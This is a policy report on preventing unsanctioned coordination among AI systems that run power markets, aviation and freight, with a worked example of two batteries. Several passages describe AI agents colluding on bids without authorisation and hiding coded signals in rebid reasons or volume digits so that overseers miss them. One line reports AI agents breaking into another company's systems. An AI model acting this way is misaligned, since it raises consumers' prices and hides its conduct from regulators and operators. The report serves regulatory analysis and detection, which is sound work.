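# Regulating Interconnected AI Systems in Energy, Aviation and Logistics to Prevent Unsanctioned Coordination

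## AI systems that run infrastructure, and what unsanctioned coordination means

Electricity grids, airlines and freight networks depend on computer systems that forecast demand, set bids, plan routes and assign equipment, and artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing part of that work. The systems belong to many different companies but share markets, power lines and airspace, so one company's system often reacts to what another's has just done. Most of this interaction is deliberate and necessary, but some of it could amount to joint action that nobody approved, such as rival power companies' bidding software keeping prices high together. Governments that want to prevent such unsanctioned coordination have to do so without disrupting the coordination needed to supply electricity and prevent aircraft collisions.

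The electricity industry uses "operator" for organisations (the California Independent System Operator manages most of that state's grid) and for the people in a control room, and the word now fits some software as well. This report uses *AI operator* only for an AI system that takes or triggers operating decisions in infrastructure. The firm that runs it is the *infrastructure company*. An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, today usually using a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text). An AI agent can serve as an AI operator, but an AI operator may also be a much narrower program that only places bids or switches equipment.

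Whether a system counts as an AI operator depends on what happens to its output. A demand forecast is advice when a person reads and weighs it, but it triggers an operating decision when it feeds a program that starts a generator.

### What AI does today

Most AI in the electricity sector still advises human operators. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), a review for the Idaho National Laboratory, covers its uses in American power transmission and distribution. The review describes a pilot at the California Independent System Operator, where staff traditionally sift outage reports by hand, often under time pressure. An AI assistant named Genie extracts the relevant facts from the reports, matches them with weather and network data, and presents the result in plain language. Staff still decide which equipment may go out of service.

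Direct control is rarer. Stewart and colleagues say the industry is cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation. Their main counterexample is the utility Entergy Louisiana, whose system uses smart-meter data to reroute power or send out repair crews. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages, a figure they take from the trade press. They also describe the system as a way to replace transformers before they fail, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from automatic switching rather than better maintenance.

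*AI for the Grid*, an overview from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an International Energy Agency finding that 70 percent of grid companies used AI to manage and plan their equipment, but only 23 percent used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. The companies preferred to keep the software in an advisory role. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported in October that forecasting and maintenance remain typical uses. It explained the caution by citing one expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. The US Department of Energy wants to go further. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* lists a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks among the 278 projects the department announced in July 2026, though the award pays for research, not a system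 in service.

Wholesale trading is the large exception, and Australia is the best example. In its National Electricity Market, which serves the east and south of the country, generators and batteries submit bids for every five-minute interval and may revise them ("rebid") as conditions change. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) defines auto-bidding as using an algorithm to determine aspects of a bid, such as its timing, price or volume, with "little or no human intervention". Auto-bidding now accounts for the vast majority of rebids from renewable plants and batteries. The analytics firm Modo Energy (2025) counted 30,000 energy bids a day in 2025, up from 5,000 in 2021.

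People disagree about how much these programs leave to human traders. Fluence, which supplies Mosaic, one of the most widely used bidding programs, gives a detailed account in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), though it has an interest in the answer. Traders at the infrastructure company choose the price bands, the limits on the battery and how much risk to take. The program forecasts prices with machine learning, reads the state of the battery and works out the best plan within those limits. When the plan changes, it sends a new bid, as often as every five minutes. Traders can override the program, and Fluence points to several days of extreme prices in June 2025 when many of them evidently did.

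Fluence concludes from this that a person is behind every bid, which is true of the strategy but cannot be true in the same sense of each bid. A day has 288 five-minute intervals, and Fluence itself calls it near impossible to bid a battery efficiently without automation. A program that chooses the time and volume of bids within limits a person set earlier is making operating decisions, even if someone is supervising it. The Australian Energy Regulator draws the line at somewhat greater autonomy, seeing a higher risk where bids go straight to the market and the infrastructure company cannot check or change them.

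In aviation, AI has stayed further from direct control. Air traffic controllers give instructions and pilots carry them out, while prediction software helps airlines plan fuel, crews and routes. In 2025, after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, the US Federal Aviation Administration used machine learning in an advisory role, to search incident reports for other airports with a similar danger. AI agents had hardly reached aviation by then. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, listed simple tasks that such agents could manage in 2025, and the only one related to aviation was booking flights.

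Automation is more mixed in freight. Planning software proposes loads and routes, often for a person to confirm, while machines on closed sites move goods by themselves. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) described the interacting AI systems then in use as rare and often highly controlled, giving automated warehouses as their example. They expected such systems to appear in energy management and transport networks in the near future. Driverless freight on public roads is newer. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in trucks with nobody at the wheel, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

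### Why infrastructure cannot do without coordination

A grid holds almost no spare energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. When a large plant fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal value, 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe and Australia. If the frequency moves outside a narrow range, protective equipment disconnects plants and customers, and each disconnection can unbalance the grid further. According to CSIS, such instability can lead to cascading failures and widespread blackouts. To prevent this, a grid manager has to direct plants owned by competing companies, and their responses have to fit together.

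Collision-avoidance units on airliners also need to coordinate, on a smaller scale. When two airliners are on converging courses, their units exchange radio messages and select opposite commands, so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other to descend. If each unit chose alone, both might order a climb.

A port's quay has limited room, so the terminal assigns each ship a window of hours. If one ship overstays, it delays the next, and the trucks and trains due to collect the next ship's containers miss their appointments. Shipping lines also carry one another's containers under contract, although they compete for the same cargo. A general ban on systems that react to rivals' systems would therefore stop much of the daily work of infrastructure.

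### Authorised, unauthorised and merely alike

*Sanctioned coordination* is joint action by AI operators that a rule, a contract or a responsible person has authorised, such as the paired commands to climb and descend. *Unsanctioned coordination* is joint or mutually adjusted action by AI operators without any such authorisation.

The definition is based on authorisation because intent and illegality are difficult tests to apply to machines. Hammond and colleagues start from the ordinary meaning of collusion, secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, and then list the difficulties. It may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading program, existing law may not cover what the program does, and unwanted cooperation can arise between systems with compatible goals as well as between competitors. A regulator can check whether a rule, contract or person approved the coordination without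 first settling what the software intended.

This definition is convenient but broad, and it includes coordination that nobody should object to. For example, the routing programs of two delivery fleets might adapt to each other, without anyone's approval, until the fleets no longer crowd the same junction. Calling conduct "unsanctioned" means that somebody should be able to investigate it, whether or not it does harm.

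Approving each system does not mean approving what the systems do together. SIPRI argues that even if every AI agent pursues the goals its user gave it, interactions among many agents can produce behaviour that none of the users wanted. It includes critical infrastructure among the areas where the consequences could be serious.

Unsanctioned coordination can arise in three ways. AI operators may exchange messages. They may adjust to one another's visible conduct without communicating. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when competitors keep prices high or output low this way, without an agreement. AI operators may also hide messages inside innocent-looking content, which is called steganography. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning systems concealed messages in ordinary text. They add that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for AI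 agents, whose ways of communicating can differ greatly from human ones.

*Correlated behaviour* occurs when systems act alike because they share a model, data or settings, without responding to one another. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Correlated behaviour can do the same damage as coordination. If a thousand batteries follow one faulty forecast and stop discharging in the same minute, the grid's frequency drops as far as it would if they had coordinated.

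### Two batteries in the evening peak

An example from a power market shows how alike these cases can look. The setting is real. Energy-Storage.news' *'One market into many'* reports that the output of large batteries in the Australian market grew from 261 megawatts (MW) at the start of 2021 to 6,100 MW at the end of 2025, and that energy trading brought in around 80 percent of their spot-market revenue in 2025. The numbers in the example below are invented.

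Companies A and B each own a battery that can deliver 100 MW. On a hot evening, after solar output fades, the market needs 90 MW more than the cheaper plants can supply. Both batteries offer their power at 100 dollars per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant is available at 400. The most expensive plant in use sets the price for all. If both companies offer their full capacity, the price is 100 dollars, each sells 45 MW, and each takes in 4,500 dollars in an hour. If only A holds back 60 MW, B covers the difference, the price stays the same, and A only loses sales. If both hold back 60 MW, the batteries supply only 80 MW, the gas plant has to run, and the price rises to 400 dollars. Each company then takes in 16,000 dollars for 40 MW, and customers pay the higher price on everything they buy from the market in that hour.

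One evening the AI operators of both companies hold back 60 MW.

The batteries may have held back power because a contract required it. A grid manager may pay battery operators to keep some charge in reserve for emergencies, and Fluence says its software helps customers meet similar security contracts. Such a contract would have authorised the restraint, and an observer who knew of it could fully explain the two low offers and the high price.

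Suppose instead that each company has handed its bidding to an AI agent that can also send messages, and that the two agents agree on 60 MW each. Each company authorised its own agent to earn money from its own battery. Neither authorised the bargain. From outside, the evening looks as it did before, only without the contract, but an investigator with access to the message logs can find the deal. (If two managers had struck it and left the software to carry it out, this would be an ordinary cartel. The Australian Energy Regulator reminds companies that bid rigging can bring criminal penalties, and that a breach through auto-bidding is still the company's breach.)

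In the tacit case, the two programs exchange no messages. Each learns by trial and error, using data that includes past prices and rival offers. One evening both happen to offer a low volume, the price jumps, and both record a good result. Later one returns to full volume, the other follows, the price collapses, and both record a bad result. After enough evenings they settle at 60 MW. Each company authorised only a program that maximises its revenue. An observer sees two sets of bids converge over weeks. The programs affect each other only through market data, which is why *AI and energy*, staff research from the Australian Energy Market Commission, the body that writes the market's rules, advises against publishing information that rivals could use to predict a generator's pricing. Fluence denies that this happens in the Australian market, saying that its own software optimises within fixed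 constraints and does not learn in this open-ended way.

Hidden signals would leave almost the same trace as tacit coordination. Australian rules require a reason for each rebid, so two AI agents could encode "60 MW tonight" in the wording of the reason or the last digit of a volume. The companies would have authorised the agents to file reasons and volumes, but not to use the code. An observer would see a routine remark about a changed forecast. Unlike tacit coordination, hidden signals include a message that could be discovered, but only by someone who already suspected where it was.

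Two batteries can also act alike without responding to each other. Suppose A and B license the same program, and its forecast puts the best price at eight o'clock, so at seven both keep their charge. Each company authorised exactly what its own battery did, and there was no joint act to authorise. Yet an observer sees two rivals make the same move in the same minute, which looks more suspicious than the gradual convergence of tacit collusion. Shared software is a realistic assumption, since WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* names Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic as the well-known products, along with a few newer ones. Modo Energy found that batteries with the same auto-bidder can earn very different revenues, partly because sites differ, but this doesn't establish whether they hold back at the same moments.

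Shared software can also lead to coordination. If the supplier's program used B's private plans to set A's bid, one battery would be responding to the other through that program. The Australian Energy Regulator expects bids made through a third party to be based on each company's own technical limits, portfolio and commercial intent, so in practice the supplier must keep its customers' bidding separate.

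Distinguishing tacit collusion from correlated behaviour requires knowing what B would have done if A had gone back to offering its full 100 MW. B would eventually have changed its bids if its program responds to A's, but not if the two programs merely share a forecast. One evening's bids cannot settle this, and even the reason for a single battery's bids is hard to infer. The Justice and Equity Centre, an Australian consumer advocate, complains in its *Submission in response to the AER’s consultation paper* (2026) that there is currently no way to distinguish a legitimate rebid from one that serves only to raise profit. The example does overstate the concern in one respect, because it has only two batteries. Two batteries gain less by holding back when more rivals are ready to fill the gap, and RenewEconomy quotes the regulator's finding that new batteries with a more diverse set of owners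 have reduced market concentration at peak times.

Governments have six broad options. They can rely on voluntary commitments and light regulation; leave the matter to each sector's existing regulators; require companies under general law to report serious incidents; require AI operators to identify themselves, keep logs and exchange data in common formats; limit what AI systems may do and connect to; or appoint a central, perhaps international, supervisor. The choice depends largely on three disputed points: whether AI operators coordinate without being told to, whether anyone can detect it, and whether central control makes infrastructure more or less resilient, meaning able to keep its essential functions after a fault and recover from it.

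## The case for voluntary commitments and light regulation

Those who favour light regulation argue that if AI makes the electricity supply more reliable, a rule that slows its adoption does harm of its own. CSIS explains that forecasting sharp rises in demand hours or days ahead lets grid managers schedule reserves and avoid the stress that can lead to rolling blackouts, and that AI tools can also help restore power sooner after an outage. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025) argues that AI could free huge amounts of transmission capacity "without building a single new line", and that the energy sector must do more to use AI.

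Defenders of this position also see little recklessness for regulators to correct. Most grid companies keep AI out of their daily operations. Further adoption will depend on trusted data, secure deployment, validation, trained staff and confidence about regulation, according to *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, an account by Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative of a meeting of American and European utility organisations. Infrastructure companies have reason to hesitate because if a program disconnects the wrong line, the company running it must deal with customers, pay for repairs and answer to the regulator, no matter who wrote the program.

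One argument for light regulation is that early rules would lock in an immature technology. Utility Dive reported on a test by the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, in which leading language models correctly answered 83 to 86 percent of multiple-choice questions about the sector. When the institute removed the answer options, accuracy fell by an average of 27 percentage points, and the best models scored between 46 and 71 percent on expert-level questions. A law based on those results might require a person to check every answer, and that requirement would remain after the models improved. Newer models may already do better. The European Union has postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems.

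Supporters of light regulation prefer to use existing institutions. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, asks in *Current intelligence* that new initiatives build on existing governance structures. The White House has proposed a national framework that would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, a machine-generated database summary that an editor had not yet reviewed.

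### What AI was worth in one cold week

RAND, an American research institute, and its European branch have tried to quantify the benefits. In *The use of AI for improving energy security*, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) modelled the European power system using PyPSA, an electricity network simulator. They compared the grid with and without widespread use of certain AI applications. RAND describes the test period as a single very cold week, when heating demand strained the grid. The researchers chose Europe because they found the best data there.

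The first application, load reduction, adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings to save energy. It more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. The second, load shifting, moves consumption to cheaper hours, for instance by delaying a washing machine until the evening. It hardly changed prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

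The evidence of benefit is limited to two applications, both on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Van Soest and colleagues found no evidence that applications on the grid's side were effective, though they acknowledge that their method may have missed an effect. They also found that combining applications did not improve energy security in every respect. The 10 percent figure comes from a cold week, when saving heat is worth most, so it can't be taken as an annual figure.

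For studying coordination, the method matters more than the week. Engineers normally use PyPSA to calculate the cheapest way to run a whole system, as if one planner controlled it, so the calculation leaves out how rival companies' programs react to one another. Thousands of real load-shifting programs might all pick the same cheap hour and create a new peak, whereas a single planner would spread the load out.

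The researchers' separate list of risks includes cyberattacks, actions that nobody can explain, illegal or unethical decisions, failures between people and machines, and dependence on one supplier. RAND gives the example of a system that diverts power from older, less efficient homes to improve the grid's overall performance. It also warns that a system could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster that its training data did not prepare it for. The list has no heading for interaction between companies' systems, although in a separate RAND simulation the grid's performance declined as more of the organisations running it adopted AI.

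RAND's advice only partly fits light regulation. It recommends sandboxes, where companies can test an AI application in a protected environment before connecting it to the grid. Most defenders of light regulation could accept those. But it also recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system, which is a legal duty rather than a voluntary commitment. Ismael Arciniegas Rueda, one of the study's lead researchers, cites Enron, whose traders manipulated California's power market in 2000 and 2001, as an example of what happens when regulation falls short.

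### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI). Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists its signatories as President Donald Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

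The law firm analysis Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the single page they signed. Each company promises four steps:

1. It monitors its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
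3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of both and oversees the work.

The accord's steps are not law, and its text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn them into legislation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither sets up a common, government-appointed auditor nor prescribes one method of testing, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Zuckerberg defended it as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

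The government's main follow-up has been to set up task forces. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. They are to consult critical infrastructure providers, among others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the force's head, the intelligence director Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders found a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its tasks include organising criminal and civil enforcement and advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

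Among the companies, OpenAI has taken the most visible step. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to the company's models and internal systems. OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord, but the accord alone does not explain them, because OpenAI was also under pressure. Its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and California sued OpenAI in the same week that ITPro reported the agreements. A report summarised in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) criticised Washington's growing dependence on private firms to assess and control their own systems.

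The accord has little bearing on coordination between infrastructure companies. Its opening principle, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely". The promise about unintended access would apply if an AI agent broke into a rival's bidding system, but not if two batteries' programs learned from market prices to hold back power, since neither program would be accessing a system it shouldn't.

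The accord also concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, while much bidding software is narrower. Fluence and Tesla did not sign it, although Musk, who runs Tesla, signed for xAI. An infrastructure company that builds an AI agent on a frontier model might count as "deploying" one, but Crowell & Moring considers it an open question whether such companies will adopt the accord.

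### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response* reports that nearly 50 infrastructure companies in six sectors now belong to the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an American industry forum that works with the government on national security. Its members include the power companies Duke Energy, NextEra Energy and Southern Company. The alliance has recently turned its attention to AI, which it says poses risks that "no single company or industry can manage alone".

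That is an unusual admission for a voluntary body, and it comes close to the problem of coordination. The alliance plans to strengthen physical and digital defences, address shared vulnerabilities and study how the sectors depend on one another. Such a study could reveal, for example, that many companies rely on the same forecasting software and so might behave in correlated ways. However, the alliance's stated aims concern attacks and weak points, and do not include checking whether members' AI operators adjust to one another in a market.

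### A 100-billion-dollar attack on the grid

Defenders of light regulation can also cite a study of a much more dramatic danger, an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that attackers would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause 100 billion dollars in economic damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

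The study considers two ways attackers could do this, either by physically damaging critical equipment or by starting a cascading blackout and then keeping the grid from recovering. It finds no single technical obstacle that AI would need to remove. The main difficulty is organisational, because the attackers would have to combine many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

GovAI therefore doubts that this scenario warrants costly safeguards of its own. An AI system that enabled less skilled attackers to black out a third of the country would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside open conflict, so it is unclear how much AI help would add to the danger. GovAI suggests that attacks causing 10 billion dollars in damage, which look considerably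 easier, may be a better threshold for safeguards.

All of this concerns deliberate attack, and the reassuring part does not apply to unsanctioned coordination. The obstacle GovAI identifies is the work of organising many simultaneous intrusions, but AI operators are already connected to the equipment they run, and a fault in shared software spreads without anyone organising it.

### Harm that arises between two companies

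The main objection to voluntary commitments is that a company can promise good behaviour only for its own system. In the earlier example, companies A and B each took in an extra 11,500 dollars an hour when both batteries held back power. If a separate auditor examined each company's program, both would find that it worked as intended, because it was meant to earn money and did. The combination of the two programs harmed customers, who paid more for power, but neither auditor would have the task of examining it.

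Prevention would cost both companies that extra income. Even when nobody profits from the harm, as with a blackout, companies have little incentive to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs an infrastructure company $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of expected damage, of which only $200,000 would fall on the company. Society would gain a net $4 million, but the company would lose $800,000, so a company that counts only its own costs will not buy the safeguard.

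A well-meaning company would also struggle to find out whether its program colludes with a rival's. It would need to know how the rival's program bids, and competitors who exchange such information may break competition law. The accord's signatories face a milder version of this problem because they have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring say may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

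Defenders of light regulation reply that the law can make companies pay for such harm without prescribing how they build their software. If courts and competition authorities impose penalties larger than the profit from holding back power, A and B will want programs that avoid doing so, and they know better than legislators how to design them. California's suit shows that a state can sue an AI company over the conduct of its agents without waiting for a new federal regulator, though the suit may fail. A self-regulatory organisation under government supervision might also give companies a safer place to agree on common standards. A sandbox could test several companies' bidding programs against one another before any of them reached the market, at modest cost and without writing a particular technology into law.

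This answer works well where an investigator can trace the harm to someone. It is weaker for tacit collusion, which leaves no message to find, and for correlated behaviour, where each company may have done nothing wrong. A penalty deters only if companies expect somebody to discover the conduct and prove who is responsible. Joint testing requires a body that can obtain rivals' programs without passing their secrets between them, and a group of AI developers is poorly placed to do that for batteries and power plants. In most countries, the regulator that already supervises the market is the obvious candidate.

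## The case for leaving it to sector regulators: electricity

Energy regulators already watch the markets in which AI operators bid. They can obtain the bids, they employ people who know why a power plant might hold back electricity, and they can fine companies. A new AI authority would need years to build the same data and engineering knowledge, so supporters of this position would extend the existing rules to software rather than create a new body.

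Energy regulators already have broad powers. Australia's can obtain a wide range of information for its monitoring work (AER, 2026). *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, lists penalties of up to 10 percent of a company's turnover, dawn raids in competition cases, and court orders that disqualify directors for up to 15 years.

An AI operator in electricity must satisfy both reliability rules, which protect the physical grid, and market rules, which protect prices. The two sets of rules differ on whether a regulator must show that somebody intended the harm.

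### Reliability rules

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, administers mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces them. If a company lets an AI agent adjust the output of a gas plant, and the agent can reach the computers that control the high-voltage grid, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards apply to the agent.

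CIP-005 requires an electronic boundary around those computers, so an agent running on a supplier's servers may enter only through access points that the company controls. CIP-007 covers the security of the machines inside the boundary. CIP-010 requires the company to know how its systems are configured and to manage changes to them. Companies may struggle to meet these duties when an AI model changes often or runs with little human oversight, according to a law-firm analysis published by Mondaq (2026). If a program retrains itself every night, records from the previous week may be little help in predicting what it will do next.

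If the agent then cuts the plant's output at the wrong moment and the company breaches a standard, the company risks a penalty whether or not anyone intended the breach. Intent does affect the size of the penalty. Under NERC's guidelines, it depends partly on whether managers took part in an intentional violation or tried to conceal one, as well as on the company's record, self-reporting and cooperation. Mondaq treats it as unsettled whether an AI system's decision creates the same legal exposure as a person's. But where a regulator doesn't have to prove intent, a company gains little by blaming its software.

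Access rules can obstruct some kinds of unsanctioned coordination. An agent inside a control system cannot strike a bargain with a rival's agent if it cannot send messages outside that system. Tacit collusion needs no such messages, because it can work through the bids that companies have to submit anyway. NERC has tended to discuss AI as a tool. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which answered a request from the US Department of Energy, concentrated on how AI could support grid reliability.

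### Market rules and intent

FERC's Anti-Manipulation Rule prohibits fraud and deceit in connection with wholesale sales of electricity. A case against an AI operator's owner would probably begin with FERC's surveillance staff, who monitor how algorithms behave in organised markets. If they found a suspicious pattern, enforcement staff could ask the company for its records. Enforcement staff would then have to show a deceptive scheme or a false statement, and that the company acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, as FERC required when it adopted the rule in 2006 in Order No. 670.

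That requirement matters a great deal for the two batteries that held back 60 MW each. If managers arranged it and disguised the reason, the case is fairly conventional. If two programs learned to do it and nobody at either company noticed, FERC would struggle to show intent, and it might also struggle to show deceit, because a high offer made openly misleads nobody. The case would be stronger if traders understood the pattern and left the programs running, since that might count as reckless. Mondaq warns that even unintentional coordination between generators with similar AI models could lead to *allegations* of tacit collusion or manipulation, which can damage a company even though they fall far short of a finding.

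Some market obligations avoid the problem. Many American generators receive payments for promising to be available when power is scarce. If an AI system's bidding strategy leaves such a plant unavailable during a shortage, its owner faces a financial penalty and possible scrutiny for manipulation. The owner of a battery with that obligation would have a reason to stop it from withholding power during a shortage, whatever its program had learned.

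The European Union's Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT) dates from 2011. A 2024 revision added duties for algorithmic trading, which it defines much as Australia defines auto-bidding. An infrastructure company that trades this way must have controls that keep its system working under stress, hold it within trading limits and stop it from sending erroneous orders. The company must also keep records and notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators. The national regulator may ask for a description of the trading strategy and its limits. A company that lacks a required control is in breach, whatever its intent.

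REMIT's ban on market manipulation also depends less on intent than the American rule does. It covers orders and trades that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and those that hold a price at an artificial level. A regulator has to prove intent only for *attempted* manipulation. A company accused of causing an artificial price can answer that it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice.

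A European regulator would therefore not have to prove intent in the case of the two batteries. It would still need to show that 400 dollars was an artificial price, which means working out what the price would have been if the batteries had competed.

### The Australian study

Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) studied this kind of coordination in *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a short internal research paper that names no individual authors. It dates from July 2024, but the Commission released it more than a year later (WattClarity, *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’*, September 2025).

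The staff asked whether the market has the features that make collusion easy, and found that it has most of them. They did not search real bids for collusion. One company's megawatt-hour is the same as another's. New plants are expensive and can take more than three years to plan and connect. The ten largest companies produced nearly 80 percent of the electricity in 2023. Customers barely reduce their consumption when the wholesale price rises. Competitors also interact frequently. In 2021 the market changed from half-hour to five-minute settlement, which raised the number of interactions from 48 to 288 a day.

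Published data is central to the argument. Every five minutes the market operator, AEMO, publishes a market forecast and data on the network's limits. With commercial software, a company can use this information to virtually see how much its competitors are due to generate for the rest of the day. The company can then change its bid and see in the next forecast how the change affected its rivals. It can also pay to use an offline copy of the program AEMO uses to select plants.

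The staff then describe how a group of bidders could raise the price. Each generator offers its power in ten price bands. It fixes the prices the day before but can move volumes between the bands until almost the last moment. In their example, generators withhold a tenth of the volume in their seven cheapest bands, so the market has to accept a more expensive offer.

An example with invented numbers shows why they find this worrying. A generator sells 500 MW at 100 dollars per megawatt-hour, earning 50,000 dollars an hour. If it withholds 50 MW, nobody else does the same and the price stays where it is, it loses 5,000 dollars an hour in revenue, partly offset by the fuel it saves. If others follow and the price reaches 150 dollars, it sells 450 MW for 67,500 dollars an hour, which is 17,500 more than before. The generator therefore risks little money by withholding and can easily try again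 the next day.

The staff think AI makes the experiment even easier. A learning program can test rivals with rapid rebids, combine far more data than a trader could, and quickly punish a competitor that undercuts the higher price. Its code also works as a kind of commitment, because rivals can learn to rely on its responses. The staff's evidence that this happens comes from petrol stations and simulated markets, not electricity.

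They found one substantial restraint in the market itself. Many generators sell much of their output in advance at a fixed price, so a higher spot price earns them nothing extra on that part. This restraint weakens over time because new contracts also become more expensive if spot prices stay high, and a patient company could wait for its old ones to expire.

The existing rules leave some room for collusion. They prohibit false or misleading bids, but a generator may change a bid because of an expectation it honestly holds, even if that expectation is unlikely and unreasonable. It's unclear whose expectation counts when software changes the bid. Companies must also have people available to respond to AEMO's instructions at all times. The staff had heard anecdotally that some companies with auto-bidding software have no trader on duty overnight, which the staff describe as a breach.

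### Recommendations and responses

The AEMC's staff saw no easy remedy. They considered it unacceptable to wait for collusion to occur, thought detection might be prohibitively expensive, and did not want to ban algorithms that also reduce costs. Their recommendations were modest:

- AEMO and policymakers should publish only the information that bidders need to bid efficiently.
- Policymakers should help customers respond to prices, so that a high price loses sales.
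- The AEMC should form a working group with the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) and the Australian Competition & Consumer Commission (ACCC) to design a response.

AEMC staff discussed stronger measures without endorsing them. AEMO could delay the release of past bids, or publish only the network limits that are restricting the market. Bidders could be required to declare when they use AI. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reported that the AEMC recommended wider information-gathering powers for the ACCC, but that proposal comes from Chan (2021). Chan's *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law* concluded that Australian law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in this market. The staff describe his proposal and list its difficulties, such as deciding which changes to an algorithm a company would have to report.

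The paper covers generators of every kind, but the public debate has centred on batteries. RenewEconomy reported that the price averaged 478 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour when batteries set it in the June quarter of 2025, almost double the figure a year earlier. This is weak evidence of collusion, because batteries tend to sell when power is scarce and a high average would be expected anyway.

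The sharpest criticism came from the energy writer Declan Kelly, in RenewEconomy's *It's been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*. Kelly argues that battery owners have different aims, since some manage a battery alongside power plants and retail customers while others have long-term contracts to honour. He adds that owners still impose their own strategy on the software, and that a battery that deviates from the others can earn more than they do. These are good reasons to doubt that a cartel of batteries would be stable, but they are weaker against the staff's scenario of very small reductions, where a company that deviated would win only a few extra megawatts. Fluence also rejects the comparison with the pricing systems in the staff's evidence and considers the existing rules sufficient, though it supports further work on how bidding systems are used.

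The official response has been slow. An independent review of the market, led by the economist Tim Nelson, agreed that the market bodies and the ACCC should work together on rule changes. In March 2026 the AER opened a review of its rebidding guideline and says it used the review to seek views on AI. The Justice and Equity Centre asked the regulator to monitor the risk of implicit collusion. The financial industry's association, AFMA, argued in its *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) that auto-bidders belonged in the AEMC's own review and that regulators should learn from financial markets. The AER then postponed further revisions, explaining that the guideline review depended on a separate market reform that AEMO had proposed to pause.

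In August 2026 the Australian Energy Regulator published its bulletin on auto-bidding. The regulator asks infrastructure companies to vet software suppliers before signing a contract, adapt the software to their circumstances and audit it regularly. For each automated rebid, it would like a record of the program's instructions, the trigger for the change and the threshold it crossed. A system log would be enough if it captured the inputs, the decision logic and the output.

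Records like these would help an investigator distinguish two batteries that share a forecast from two that respond to each other. But the bulletin has no legal force, and companies need not keep records in this form until the AER amends its guideline. In *Electricity Market Participants on Notice* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates expects the suggestions to influence the eventual amendments.

### Great Britain and Arizona

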